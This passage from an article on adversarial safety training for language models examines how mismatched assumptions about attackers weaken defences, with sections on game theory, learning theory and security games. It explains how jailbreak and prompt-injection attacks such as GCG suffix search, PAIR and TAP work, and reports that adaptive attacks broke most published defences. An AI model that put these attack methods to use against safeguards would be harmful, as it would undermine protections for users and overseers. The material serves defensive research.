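# Attacker model misspecification in game-theoretic safety training

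## The training game and the attacker it assumes

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning model harder to fool or abuse. Developers repeatedly look for inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them properly. In safety training for language models, they often set this up as a game in which a simulated attacker searches for text that makes the model behave harmfully, and the model learns to resist. The simulated attacker stands in for people the developers have never met, so the developers must assume what it may type, how long it may search, what it can see and what its goal is. These assumptions make up the attacker model, which is misspecified when it differs from the attackers the system faces in use.

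In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, against an attack called GCG, which builds strings of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that look like gibberish. GCG succeeded on 90.5% of the benchmark's standard harmful requests against Zephyr 7B, a model from the same base without safety training, and on 0.0% against R2D2. The training helped little against two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to write readable prompts. PAIR's success rate was 70.0% against Zephyr and 57.5% against R2D2, and TAP's was 83.0% and 76.5%. R2D2 complied with only 1% of the same requests when they were sent without an attack.

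Newer defences have the same weakness. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, failed on 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but on 96% when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a search that adjusted to the model's responses. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests written in the past tense or in another language. The choice of attacker in training matters a good deal. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained otherwise identical models on different attacks, and found that robustness did not generalise from a single fixed family of attacks but did generalise from attacks discovered by a trained attacker. Across five unfamiliar kinds of attack, the second model's average harm score fell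 by 43.2%, though by only 20 to 28% against PAIR.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words an input to get harmful help that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, so that an AI agent working for the user reads them and sends out private data or deletes something. Red teaming means attacking a system to find and fix such failures.

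Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked tasks or requests on which the attack achieves its aim. The figure means little without the attacker's budget and the judge, which is the model or rule that decides what counts as success. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the resulting computer code would not run. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time. The researchers still chose Llama Guard because it rarely raised a false alarm (7%), even though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The same attack on the same model could therefore have quite different success rates depending on the judge.

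### Gradient attacks, language-model attackers and people

An attacker's options depend first on its access to the model. With white-box access, it has the model's weights and can compute gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read the responses, which sometimes give the probabilities of possible outputs but are often just text.

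Gradient attacks need white-box access to at least one model. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short run of tokens. It searches for a suffix that makes the reply likely to open with a particular affirmative phrase, on the assumption that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much every possible token swap would help and shortlists the best candidates at every position. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from the shortlist, typically 512, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the best and repeats. Five hundred steps take about 256,000 queries for one request. The suffix usually has no natural meaning,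 so a filter for improbable text can often catch it. Suffixes can also work on models they weren't built on. In 2023, those built on open models succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time against Claude.

GCG has since had more than thirty successors, but Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks unreliable in 2025. *Claudini* (2026) described coding agents that recombine existing algorithms into stronger ones. The best resulting algorithm reached 100% success in prompt injections against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The test only required forcing the model to output one fixed word.

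Language-model attackers need only black-box access. In PAIR, the attacking model receives a description of the forbidden content and a style of persuasion, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and writes a prompt. The target answers and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score and tries again. Chao and colleagues ran thirty conversations in parallel, each at most three rounds long, so PAIR used at most 90 queries per request. TAP, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues presented in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), turns this chain into a tree. The attacker writes several variants in each round, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the highest-scoring of the rest seed the next round. Removing the branching lowered TAP's success against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, and removing the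 pruning nearly doubled the number of queries it needed.

PAIR and TAP use a language model without further training, whereas reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights by rewarding it for prompts that work. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker gets five attempts per session, sees the target's response and a score after each, and plays 32 sessions for every attacked request. An algorithm then shifts its weights towards the attempts that scored better than the rest of their group. An attacker can earn the reward by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one that the target will answer. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore multiply a score for getting past the refusal by a score for preserving the original intent, so that a zero on either makes the reward zero. The method yields a reusable attacker that writes readable text. It also needs a starting model that will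 write attacks, which a safety-trained one may not do. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, had to replace Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose refusals had been removed.

Human red teamers need time, a way to submit inputs and some feedback. They write an attack, see how the system responds and revise, using what they know about the setting. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which competitors attacked AI agents behind various defences and could follow each agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. The scoring deducted points for every token used, to reward inventiveness over volume. The competitors beat every challenge. A fixed set of old human jailbreaks is a much weaker test. HarmBench includes jailbreak templates that were already in circulation, and they succeed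 against R2D2 only 5.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Zephyr, but the people who wrote them had never seen R2D2 and could not adapt their attacks to it.

### The objective

The usual mathematical form of the game comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

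$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input x might be a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of allowed changes. The loss L measures how wrong the model, with parameters θ, is on the altered input x + δ, so the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed attack. E is the average of that loss over examples drawn from the data distribution D, and the outer minimum selects the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Planning against the worst case like this goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formula carries over to a language model if x is a request, x + δ is replaced with any text the attacker may send instead, and L is high when the reply is harmful.

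For images, Mądry and colleagues could define S exactly, as the set of changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. They searched it with projected gradient descent, which takes a step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into S if it falls outside, and repeats. If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack can fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

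It also assumes that someone has found the true maximum, but gradient descent finds only a bad case, which may not be the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images and saw no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but they could not rule out isolated inputs with a far higher loss. Both problems are harder for text, because there is no agreed equivalent of the pixel limit for rewording, translation or role-play, and searching over discrete tokens is much less reliable than searching over pixel values.

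### Why it is a game, and who moves first

In the formula, the attacker tries to raise the loss L and the defender tries to lower it. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. Under the minimax rule, the defender chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss.

The order of moves can decide the outcome of a game. Suppose a defender can install one of two filters, each of which stops a different one of two attacks. The attack always succeeds if the attacker sees the filter before choosing, and always fails if the defender sees the attack first. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has none with fixed choices, because one player can always gain by switching. If both players choose by tossing a coin, they are in equilibrium and the attack succeeds half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of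 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has an equilibrium if players can randomise. The loss surfaces of neural networks do not meet the conditions of such theorems. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that the order of moves is then part of the problem's definition, and that finding the best solution is in general computationally intractable.

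In safety training, who moves first depends on the timescale. Within a single exchange, the attacker does. *MAGIC* (2026) models red teaming this way and requires the best possible reply to each prompt the attacker could send, including prompts it is unlikely to choose. Over the life of a product, the defender moves first, because a company trains and releases a model before attackers study it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower observes and responds. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the same ordering to the rounds of a conversation, since a jailbreaker reads the model's last answer before writing the next prompt. A leader can choose well only by predicting how the follower will respond, and in adversarial training the attacker model supplies that prediction.

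Researchers disagree about whether the game is zero-sum. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed that image-classifier training usually has the attacker maximize and the defender minimize the same convenient substitute for the error rate, and that this substitution voids the robustness guarantee. They gave each player its own objective instead. With language models, an attacker that wins whenever the defender's answer is bad can win by provoking gibberish, which is why Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum form. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, base their method on the zero-sum form.

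### The four parts of an attacker model

An attacker model has four parts. The strategy set contains all the inputs the attacker may try, the S of the formula. The search method and budget determine how it looks through that set and how many attempts, how much computing and how much text it may spend. Knowledge and access cover what it can see of the model and its defences. The goal is whatever its search tries to achieve. A difference between the assumed attacker and the real one in any of the four is misspecification. R2D2's training attacker and PAIR differ in all of them:

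| Part | GCG as R2D2's training attacker | PAIR as test attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy set | Token strings, readable or not | Readable prompts by a language model |
| Search method and budget | Gradient-guided swaps; five steps on 8 of 180 stored strings in each of 500 training rounds | Rewriting after each failure; at most 90 queries in the original design |
| Knowledge and access | Weights and gradients | Replies and a judge's scores |
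| Goal | Make a fixed target text likely | Get a reply the judge counts as harmful |

The R2D2 result demonstrates that misspecification hurts, but with so many differences at once, it provides little evidence about which one was responsible. Readable text alone does not fully explain the result, because AutoDAN, which evolves readable, handwritten jailbreaks by mutation and selection, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against Zephyr and only 10.5% against R2D2.

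Models that score text, such as those that rank search results, provide cleaner evidence on the strategy set. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against gradient-guided word swaps protects them against word swaps, but not reliably against content injection, where the attacker inserts extra material. Training on content injection protects against it but typically helps less with word swaps.

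The test attacker, like the training attacker, is a stand-in for real attackers. Developers use the training attacker to shape a model and the test attacker to measure the result, but real attackers come later, with their own aims and methods. If the test attacker resembles the training attacker, a defence built on a misspecified attacker will pass. R2D2 would have looked almost fully robust on standard requests if GCG had been its only test. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting the attack to each defence and searching more extensively, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

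## What a wrong attacker model costs in theory

Nasr and colleagues found a gap between the success rates that developers report and the rates that other attackers achieve. Such a gap can arise because the developers left the damaging attacks out of the attacker model, or because they allowed for the attacks but failed to find them.

Let M be the set of inputs that the attacker model allows and R the set that real attackers draw on. L(θ, a) is the loss when attack a meets a model with parameters θ, and â is the most damaging attack that the training search found. Then

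$$\max_{a\in R} L(\theta,a)-L(\theta,\hat a)=\underbrace{\Big[\max_{a\in R} L(\theta,a)-\max_{a\in M} L(\theta,a)\Big]}_{\text{set error}}+\underbrace{\Big[\max_{a\in M} L(\theta,a)-L(\theta,\hat a)\Big]}_{\text{search error}}$$

The equation always holds, because the right-hand side only subtracts the worst case over M and adds it back.

The search error cannot be negative, because the search looks only inside M and so cannot find an attack worse than the worst one there. A perfect search makes this error zero. The set error is positive when real attackers have a worse attack than any the developers allowed for, and negative when the worst attack in M is worse than any that real attackers use. The two errors can cancel, so a weak search through too large a set may give roughly the right loss by luck.

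More computing power reduces the search error but not the set error. Most of PAIR's rewritten requests lie outside the set of suffixes that GCG searched during R2D2's training, so more GCG search would not have found them.

### Two attacks and one training budget

Suppose a defender has a fixed amount of training effort and faces two kinds of attack, readable prompts and token strings. It puts a share p of the effort into defending against readable prompts and the rest into defending against token strings. Its loss is 0.8 − 0.7p under readable prompts and 0.1 + 0.5p under token strings. The numbers are invented to illustrate a tradeoff in which training more against one attack weakens protection against the other.

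| What the defender plans for | p | Loss, readable | Loss, token strings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable attacks only | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Token strings only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The worse of the two (minimax) | 0.583 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A defender that models only readable attacks chooses p = 1 and reports a loss of 0.10. If attackers can also use token strings, the true worst-case loss is 0.60, and the gap of 0.50 is all set error. The minimax defender chooses the p at which the two losses are equal, because moving p in either direction would increase one of them. The loss is 0.8 − 0.7p from readable attacks and 0.1 + 0.5p from token strings, so they are equal at p ≈ 0.583.

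If token-string attacks never come, the minimax defender loses 0.39 when it could have lost 0.10, and the extra 0.29 comes from protection it did not need. The gap formula does not capture this extra loss, because the defender's reported and actual losses are both 0.39. An accurate report therefore does not show that the defence was a good choice.

In this example the defender loses more from unnecessary caution (0.29) than from the omission (0.60 − 0.39 = 0.21). A defender who put the chance of token-string attacks below 58% would therefore do better on average to ignore them. But this holds only if the chance does not depend on the defence, and attackers who study a released model will target its weaknesses.

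### The minimax guarantee

The attraction of minimax is that it needs no forecast. Let v be the smallest worst-case loss over M that any defence can achieve, and θ* a defence that achieves it. For every attack a in M,

$$L(\theta^*,a)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in M}L(\theta^*,a')\;=\;v.$$

This argument does not depend on the attacker's goal. As long as the attacker stays inside M, the loss is at most v, which is 0.39 in the example, even if the attacker knows the defence in full and however well it chooses. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about the equilibrium of their self-play game that offers a similar kind of protection, under its own idealised conditions.

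In practice, training can lose the guarantee even when M is right. Suppose the defender in the example includes both attacks, but its search for token strings is weak and finds attacks that do only half the possible damage. It then estimates the token-string loss as 0.05 + 0.25p and balances this underestimate against the loss from the other attack. It settles on p = 0.79 and reports a loss of 0.25, while the best token-string attack causes a loss of 0.49. The weak search makes the defender underestimate its loss and put too much training effort into the other attack.

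A defender can also go wrong by optimising against a predicted response instead of the worst one. If it expects half the attacks to be readable and half to be token strings, its average loss is 0.45 − 0.1p, so it chooses p = 1 and expects a loss of 0.35. Attackers who notice can switch entirely to token strings and raise the loss to 0.60. A trained language-model attacker serves as such a prediction, because the defender learns to resist whatever that attacker tends to write.

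### Learning against an unknown strategy set

Developers of language models cannot write M down. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a learner of binary classifiers can still guarantee when it does not know which changes an attacker may make and can only query an attack procedure. The strongest procedure in the paper is a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns an allowed variant of the example that the classifier mislabels or certifies that none exists.

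These results depend on two measures of how rich a class of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it must be finite for ordinary learning from random examples. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by picking the examples one at a time. The class is online learnable if this number is finite.

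The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. Classifiers that place a cut-off somewhere among n points on a line and label everything up to it positive have a VC dimension of 1. Their Littlestone dimension is about log₂ n, because the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare each answer wrong. With a million points, the opponent can force about 20 mistakes, and with infinitely many points there is no limit.

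Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner with a perfect oracle can learn a class robustly if and only if the class is online learnable. Half of the proof is an algorithm much like adversarial training. It uses the oracle to attack each training example, feeds every successful attack to an online learner, and repeats until a full pass produces no successful attack. If some classifier in the class resists every attack, the Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes the online learner can make, so the process must stop.

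There is also a lower bound. Even a learner that knows the exact distribution of clean examples needs a number of oracle calls that grows with the Littlestone dimension, because it must still work out which of many possible strategy sets the attacker has. If the strategy set is explicitly known, a finite VC dimension is enough. Cut-offs among infinitely many points can therefore be learned when the attacker is known, but not when the attacker is unknown, however good the oracle is.

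Nobody has a perfect oracle for realistic attacks, and building one is generally intractable even for simple strategy sets. The researchers therefore considered a learner with access to a particular attacker A, which may miss attacks that exist. The learner plays against A, updates after every defeat, and outputs a classifier that has survived enough of A's attacks. The theorem guarantees a low error rate only against future attacks from A. Surviving A is evidence that A rarely finds the classifier's weaknesses, but a stronger attacker may find them easily. Even this guarantee assumes that A does not learn or adapt over time and that some classifier in the class withstands it completely.

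The theorem does not guarantee robustness to other attackers, but this does not mean that they will succeed. In the CHASE experiments, robustness to a trained attacker partly carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Montasser and colleagues left open when robustness to the training attacker extends to a different test attacker.

They also analysed a defender that keeps learning after release. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the input and its correct label, then updates. If some classifier in the class resists all the attacks, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class, whoever the attacker is and however it changes. This is their only result that holds when the attacker model is completely wrong, but the bound may be useless in practice. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers.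 For a network with 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, that limit is 112 billion successful attacks.

### Adversary shift

A further gap appears even with the right strategy set and a perfect search, because a model is trained on a finite sample and then used on new examples. This problem affects all machine learning, but it is worse in adversarial training. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, compared the loss under attack on new data with the loss under attack on the training data, and split the expected difference into two parts. The first is the ordinary overfitting that would occur if the attacked examples were fixed data. The second, which they call adversary shift, arises because the attacks depend on the model.

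Adversary shift is a model's average loss under attacks designed for it, minus its average loss under attacks designed for a second model trained on an independently drawn data set. Both attacks are applied to the second model's data set, and each uses the allowed changes that are worst for its target model. The difference cannot be negative, because no other allowed changes hurt the first model more than the ones chosen to be worst for it. A large value indicates that the first model has adapted too closely to the particular changes it saw in training.

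The proof assumes a saddle point, here a Nash equilibrium between the model and its attacker. Convex problems such as logistic regression satisfy this assumption, but neural networks may not. The wider phenomenon is still easy to observe in neural networks. Bennouna and colleagues trained an image classifier against projected gradient descent for 200 passes through the data. Its error rate on attacked test images rose from a low of 46.8% to 53.9% by the end. Their own method, which gives extra weight to high-loss examples, limited the rise to 1.8 points and ended at 49.6%. Stopping the ordinary training early did better, at 46.9%. These figures do not separate adversary shift from ordinary overfitting, so they support the theorem only loosely.

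### Misjudged human attackers

The best experimental evidence on how much a defender loses by mispredicting an attacker comes from physical security. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random schedule, and an attacker observes it and picks a target. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with a program based on this game, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service followed in 2009. The programs modeled the attacker as perfectly rational, meaning one who always picks the target with the highest expected payoff and breaks ties in the defender's favor.

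Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested that assumption on 218 people, mostly or entirely engineering students, who played 2,960 games. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player chose one door to rob. Each door had its own reward and penalty for each side. Players received a base payment of $8, plus or minus 15 cents per point. Before choosing, they saw either no earlier rounds, five, twenty, or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

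The researchers compared several ways of placing the guards. DOBSS, the airport's algorithm, assumes that the player is perfectly rational. MAXIMIN maximizes the defender's worst result over all doors. The researchers' own algorithm, COBRA, lies between the two. It assumes that the player may choose any door whose payoff is within a set margin of the best, and it plans for the one that is worst for the defender. It also assumes that people partly believe the guards are spread evenly, regardless of their actual placement.

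In one set of payoffs, DOBSS, which is optimal against a perfect opponent, predicted an average reward of 0.39 points for the defender. When the human players knew the exact probabilities, it earned −2.19, because only 12.5% of them chose a door that gave the defender as much as predicted. MAXIMIN, which makes no prediction about the opponent's choice, did better than DOBSS. It placed the guards so that the defender would lose no more than 1.63 points on average, whichever door a player chose. A version of COBRA, which makes a modest allowance for error, did best. It predicted −0.30 and earned −0.33, and 95% of players chose a door it had allowed for.

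COBRA's success only partly supports the psychology behind it. The winning version assumed that players held a partly mistaken belief about the guards, even though the players had been given the exact probabilities. A version that dropped this assumption, as the theory recommended, did worse. With another set of payoffs, in which small errors by the player did the defender less harm, DOBSS beat every alternative when players had full information. Researchers later found a COBRA setting that did slightly better than DOBSS (−1.35 against −1.50), but only after trying others.

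The fourth set of payoffs was zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, preparing for small mistakes by the attacker changes nothing, as Pita and colleagues also proved. The attacker's best choice is already the worst one for the defender, so any mistake helps the defender. In the other games, the attacker's mistakes could hurt the defender too.

Quantal response offers a different account of imperfect attackers, in which better options are more likely but never certain. In the form that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, used, the attacker picks target i with probability

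$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}},$$

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i and λ measures rationality. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the perfectly rational one. With λ = 0.76, a value fitted to earlier players, a target worth one point more is about twice as likely to be chosen. In a similar online game with paid crowd workers, defences based on this model earned significantly more than COBRA.

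The success of quantal response prompted a challenge from researchers who doubted that defenders should model how attackers think at all. Pita, John and colleagues introduced MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. When the attacker departs from its best choice, MATCH limits the defender's loss in proportion to what the attacker gives up. MATCH beat the quantal-response defence across more than 100 sets of payoffs, even after the latter's λ had been refitted with plenty of data.

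Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested adversary models with 547 people and 11,102 games. They kept the random element of quantal response but replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, all of which players could see. They estimated the weights from only 33 players. The revised model's predictions fitted the choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for standard quantal response. According to the fitted weights, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of meeting a guard put players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward.

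A defence based on the revised model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs, lost in one and showed no significant difference in eight. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same model of preferences and tuned its main setting, the lead shrank to five wins against three. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing attackers' preferences, which a cautious method like MATCH can also use. The revised defence also beat the perfect-rationality defence against current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the crowd workers. But none of these players was a real attacker with much at stake, and the researchers had picked payoffs for which the competing methods gave different answers.

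*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the damage to how the standard solution treats ties. It simulates a defender placing decoys in a computer network. The optimal defence against a perfectly rational attacker often makes several targets equally attractive to that attacker, and the solution assumes the attacker will choose the one that hurts the defender least. A slightly random attacker spreads its attacks over all of them. When the attacker is almost perfectly rational, the calculation therefore overstates how well the defence does by the difference between the defender's best payoff among the tied targets and its average payoff across them. In a 16-machine network, the error was about half a point. With an older system for scoring the severity of software flaws, it was about 17 points, with a predicted payoff of −63.1 and a real one near −80. The tie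 in the two-attack example above was harmless because the defender's losses were equal. In this simulation the defender's losses differ between targets that the attacker finds equally attractive, which can happen only when the two sides value the targets differently.

Rahman and colleagues then planned for a quantal-response attacker but deliberately assumed the wrong level of rationality. The resulting defence beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of assumed rationality, true rationality and network, and it also held up against several attackers that did not follow the quantal formula. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points to attackers that concentrated on the single best target, because it guards against mistakes that such attackers do not make. Planning for six levels of rationality at once, a simple method similar to training against several attackers, gained only about another 0.1 points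 against the most rational attackers.

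## How two attacker-defender training methods specify the attacker

In a security game, the attacker model is a formula with a few parameters. When language models train against each other, the training prompts, the rewards, the judge and the model that plays the attacker implicitly determine the attacker model. Two methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 make these choices differently. Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, has a single model play both sides of a zero-sum game, while AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, has two models play a game that is not zero-sum.

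### A round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts from a seed, which is a plainly worded request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of synthetic prompts for safety training. Liu and colleagues sampled 26,000 seeds. Half are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged.

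One model plays both attacker and defender, and a written instruction sets its role. As the attacker, it reasons in private and then writes a prompt based on a seed prompt. It should make a harmful seed stealthier without losing its intent, and make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As the defender, it sees only the finished prompt, reasons in private and replies. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, then labels the prompt as harmful or not, and the reply as harmful or not and as a refusal or not.

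The defender gains h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

| Prompt, according to WildGuard | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
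| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

The attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender cannot do well by refusing everything. Two other rewards are separate from the zero-sum score. Both roles receive a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker receives one when WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed.

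This last reward discourages the attacker from hiding a prompt's harmfulness too well. A jailbreaker wants a prompt that no classifier flags as harmful, but Self-RedTeam's attacker loses the reward if WildGuard no longer classifies its prompt as harmful.

After each batch, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the shared weights to make the better-scoring prompts and replies more likely. It compares scores only within a role, which Liu and colleagues found critical because the two roles train the same weights for opposite rewards. Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the win rate in a test of instruction following fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in ordinary question-and-answer training raised it to 38.1% but made the model less robust to jailbreaks than the game alone did. WildJailbreak's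 ready-made jailbreaks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 27.2% after the game alone and 37.2% after the mixture.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues motivate the game with a theorem about a simplified version of it, in which an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. If the attacker's strategy and the defender's strategy π* form a Nash equilibrium, then

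$$r\big(y,\pi^*(y)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt } y,$$

where r is the judge's score for the defender's reply. At equilibrium, in other words, the judge rates the reply to every possible prompt as safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. If an attacker always sent this prompt, the defender would score −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other, so the defender must score −1 at equilibrium. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium.

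The proof works only if a refusal never scores below zero. It defines safety by the judge's verdicts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety where the judge is wrong. It also assumes that the attacker can find and send any prompt that would increase its reward, however strange, which rules out both the set error and the search error. An attacker that rewrites about 13,000 seeds over 200 training steps is far from meeting this assumption.

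The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their replies at random. *MAGIC* describes the guarantee as holding only in expectation. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best reply is a refusal worth 0. To a second prompt, the defender gives an excellent answer worth 1 nine times in ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 one time in ten, for an average of 0.8. The attacker has no reason to switch to the second prompt, and the defender has no reason to improve its reply to a prompt it never receives. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though one reply in ten to the second prompt is unsafe. The stricter equilibrium in *MAGIC* rules this out because it also covers prompts the attacker never sends.

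In an appendix, Liu and colleagues explain that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. They also treat the two extra rewards, which are not zero-sum, as constraints on the players. The attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Training enforces these constraints only through penalties.

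They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but its proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the limits exclude. A defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one could replace it, if such a defender exists. The proof's attacker has a similar problem because it always sends the same harmful prompt and so cannot produce harmless ones.

The scores in the table above fit the theorem only if h is larger than f. If h equals f, a harmful answer to a prompt that WildGuard classifies as harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal.

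### A round of AdvGame

AdvGame also starts from WildJailbreak's plain requests, but its attacker and defender are separate models. The attacker writes two prompts for each plain request, or seed. A third language model acts as the judge and rejects any prompt that no longer has the seed's meaning. The defender, which never sees the seed, writes two replies to each remaining prompt, and the judge compares them side by side. For a harmless seed, the more helpful reply wins. For a harmful seed, the reply that better deflects the user towards safe, related information wins. A bare refusal counts as poor deflection.

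The judge then compares the attacker's two prompts by looking at the winning reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. Both models learn from these comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winning text more likely relative to the losing text.

If the seed is harmful, the attacker wins with the prompt that drew the more compliant reply, and if it is harmless, with the prompt that drew the more evasive reply. Paulus and colleagues did not make the game zero-sum, which would have rewarded the attacker for any reply that the defender's judge scores poorly. The attacker could then win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. This is much easier than disguising a harmful request, and they argue that training would end far from the equilibrium, with a defender that is not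 robust.

This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the prompt were harmless, the defender would then earn the full h + f for gibberish, so the attacker would gain nothing by provoking it. If the prompt were harmful, the defender would earn h − f, so the attacker would gain something, but less than from a harmful answer.

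A penalty keeps AdvGame's attacks readable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacker's output has drifted from that of the model it started as, and AdvGame subtracts a multiple of it from the attacker's reward. Under this penalty, the ideal attacker writes prompt x for seed s with probability

$$\rho^*(x\mid s)\;\propto\;\rho_{\text{ref}}(x\mid s)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where ρ_ref is the starting model, R(x) is the average reward for x, and β, here 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal attacker is thus the starting model with its output reweighted towards prompts that work.

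A comparison of two 20-token strings shows how strong the penalty is. The starting model gives each token of a readable phrase a probability of 0.3, and each token of a string resembling a GCG suffix a probability of 1 in 100,000. The suffix becomes as likely as the phrase only if its reward is about 20.6 points higher. In the preference model behind DPO, the judge would have to favour the suffix by odds of nearly a billion to one. The penalty effectively removes such strings from the strategy set, even though no rule forbids them. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit. They aim for robustness to natural-language attacks and leave the rest to filters that catch improbable text.

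AdvGame has an equilibrium, but there is no proof that the defender is safe there. Because the defender also has a KL penalty, unsafe replies become rare at equilibrium but remain possible. The equilibrium defender also knows the original seed, whereas the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and must infer whether the original request was harmful.

### The limits on each attacker

| Limit | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
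|---|---|---|
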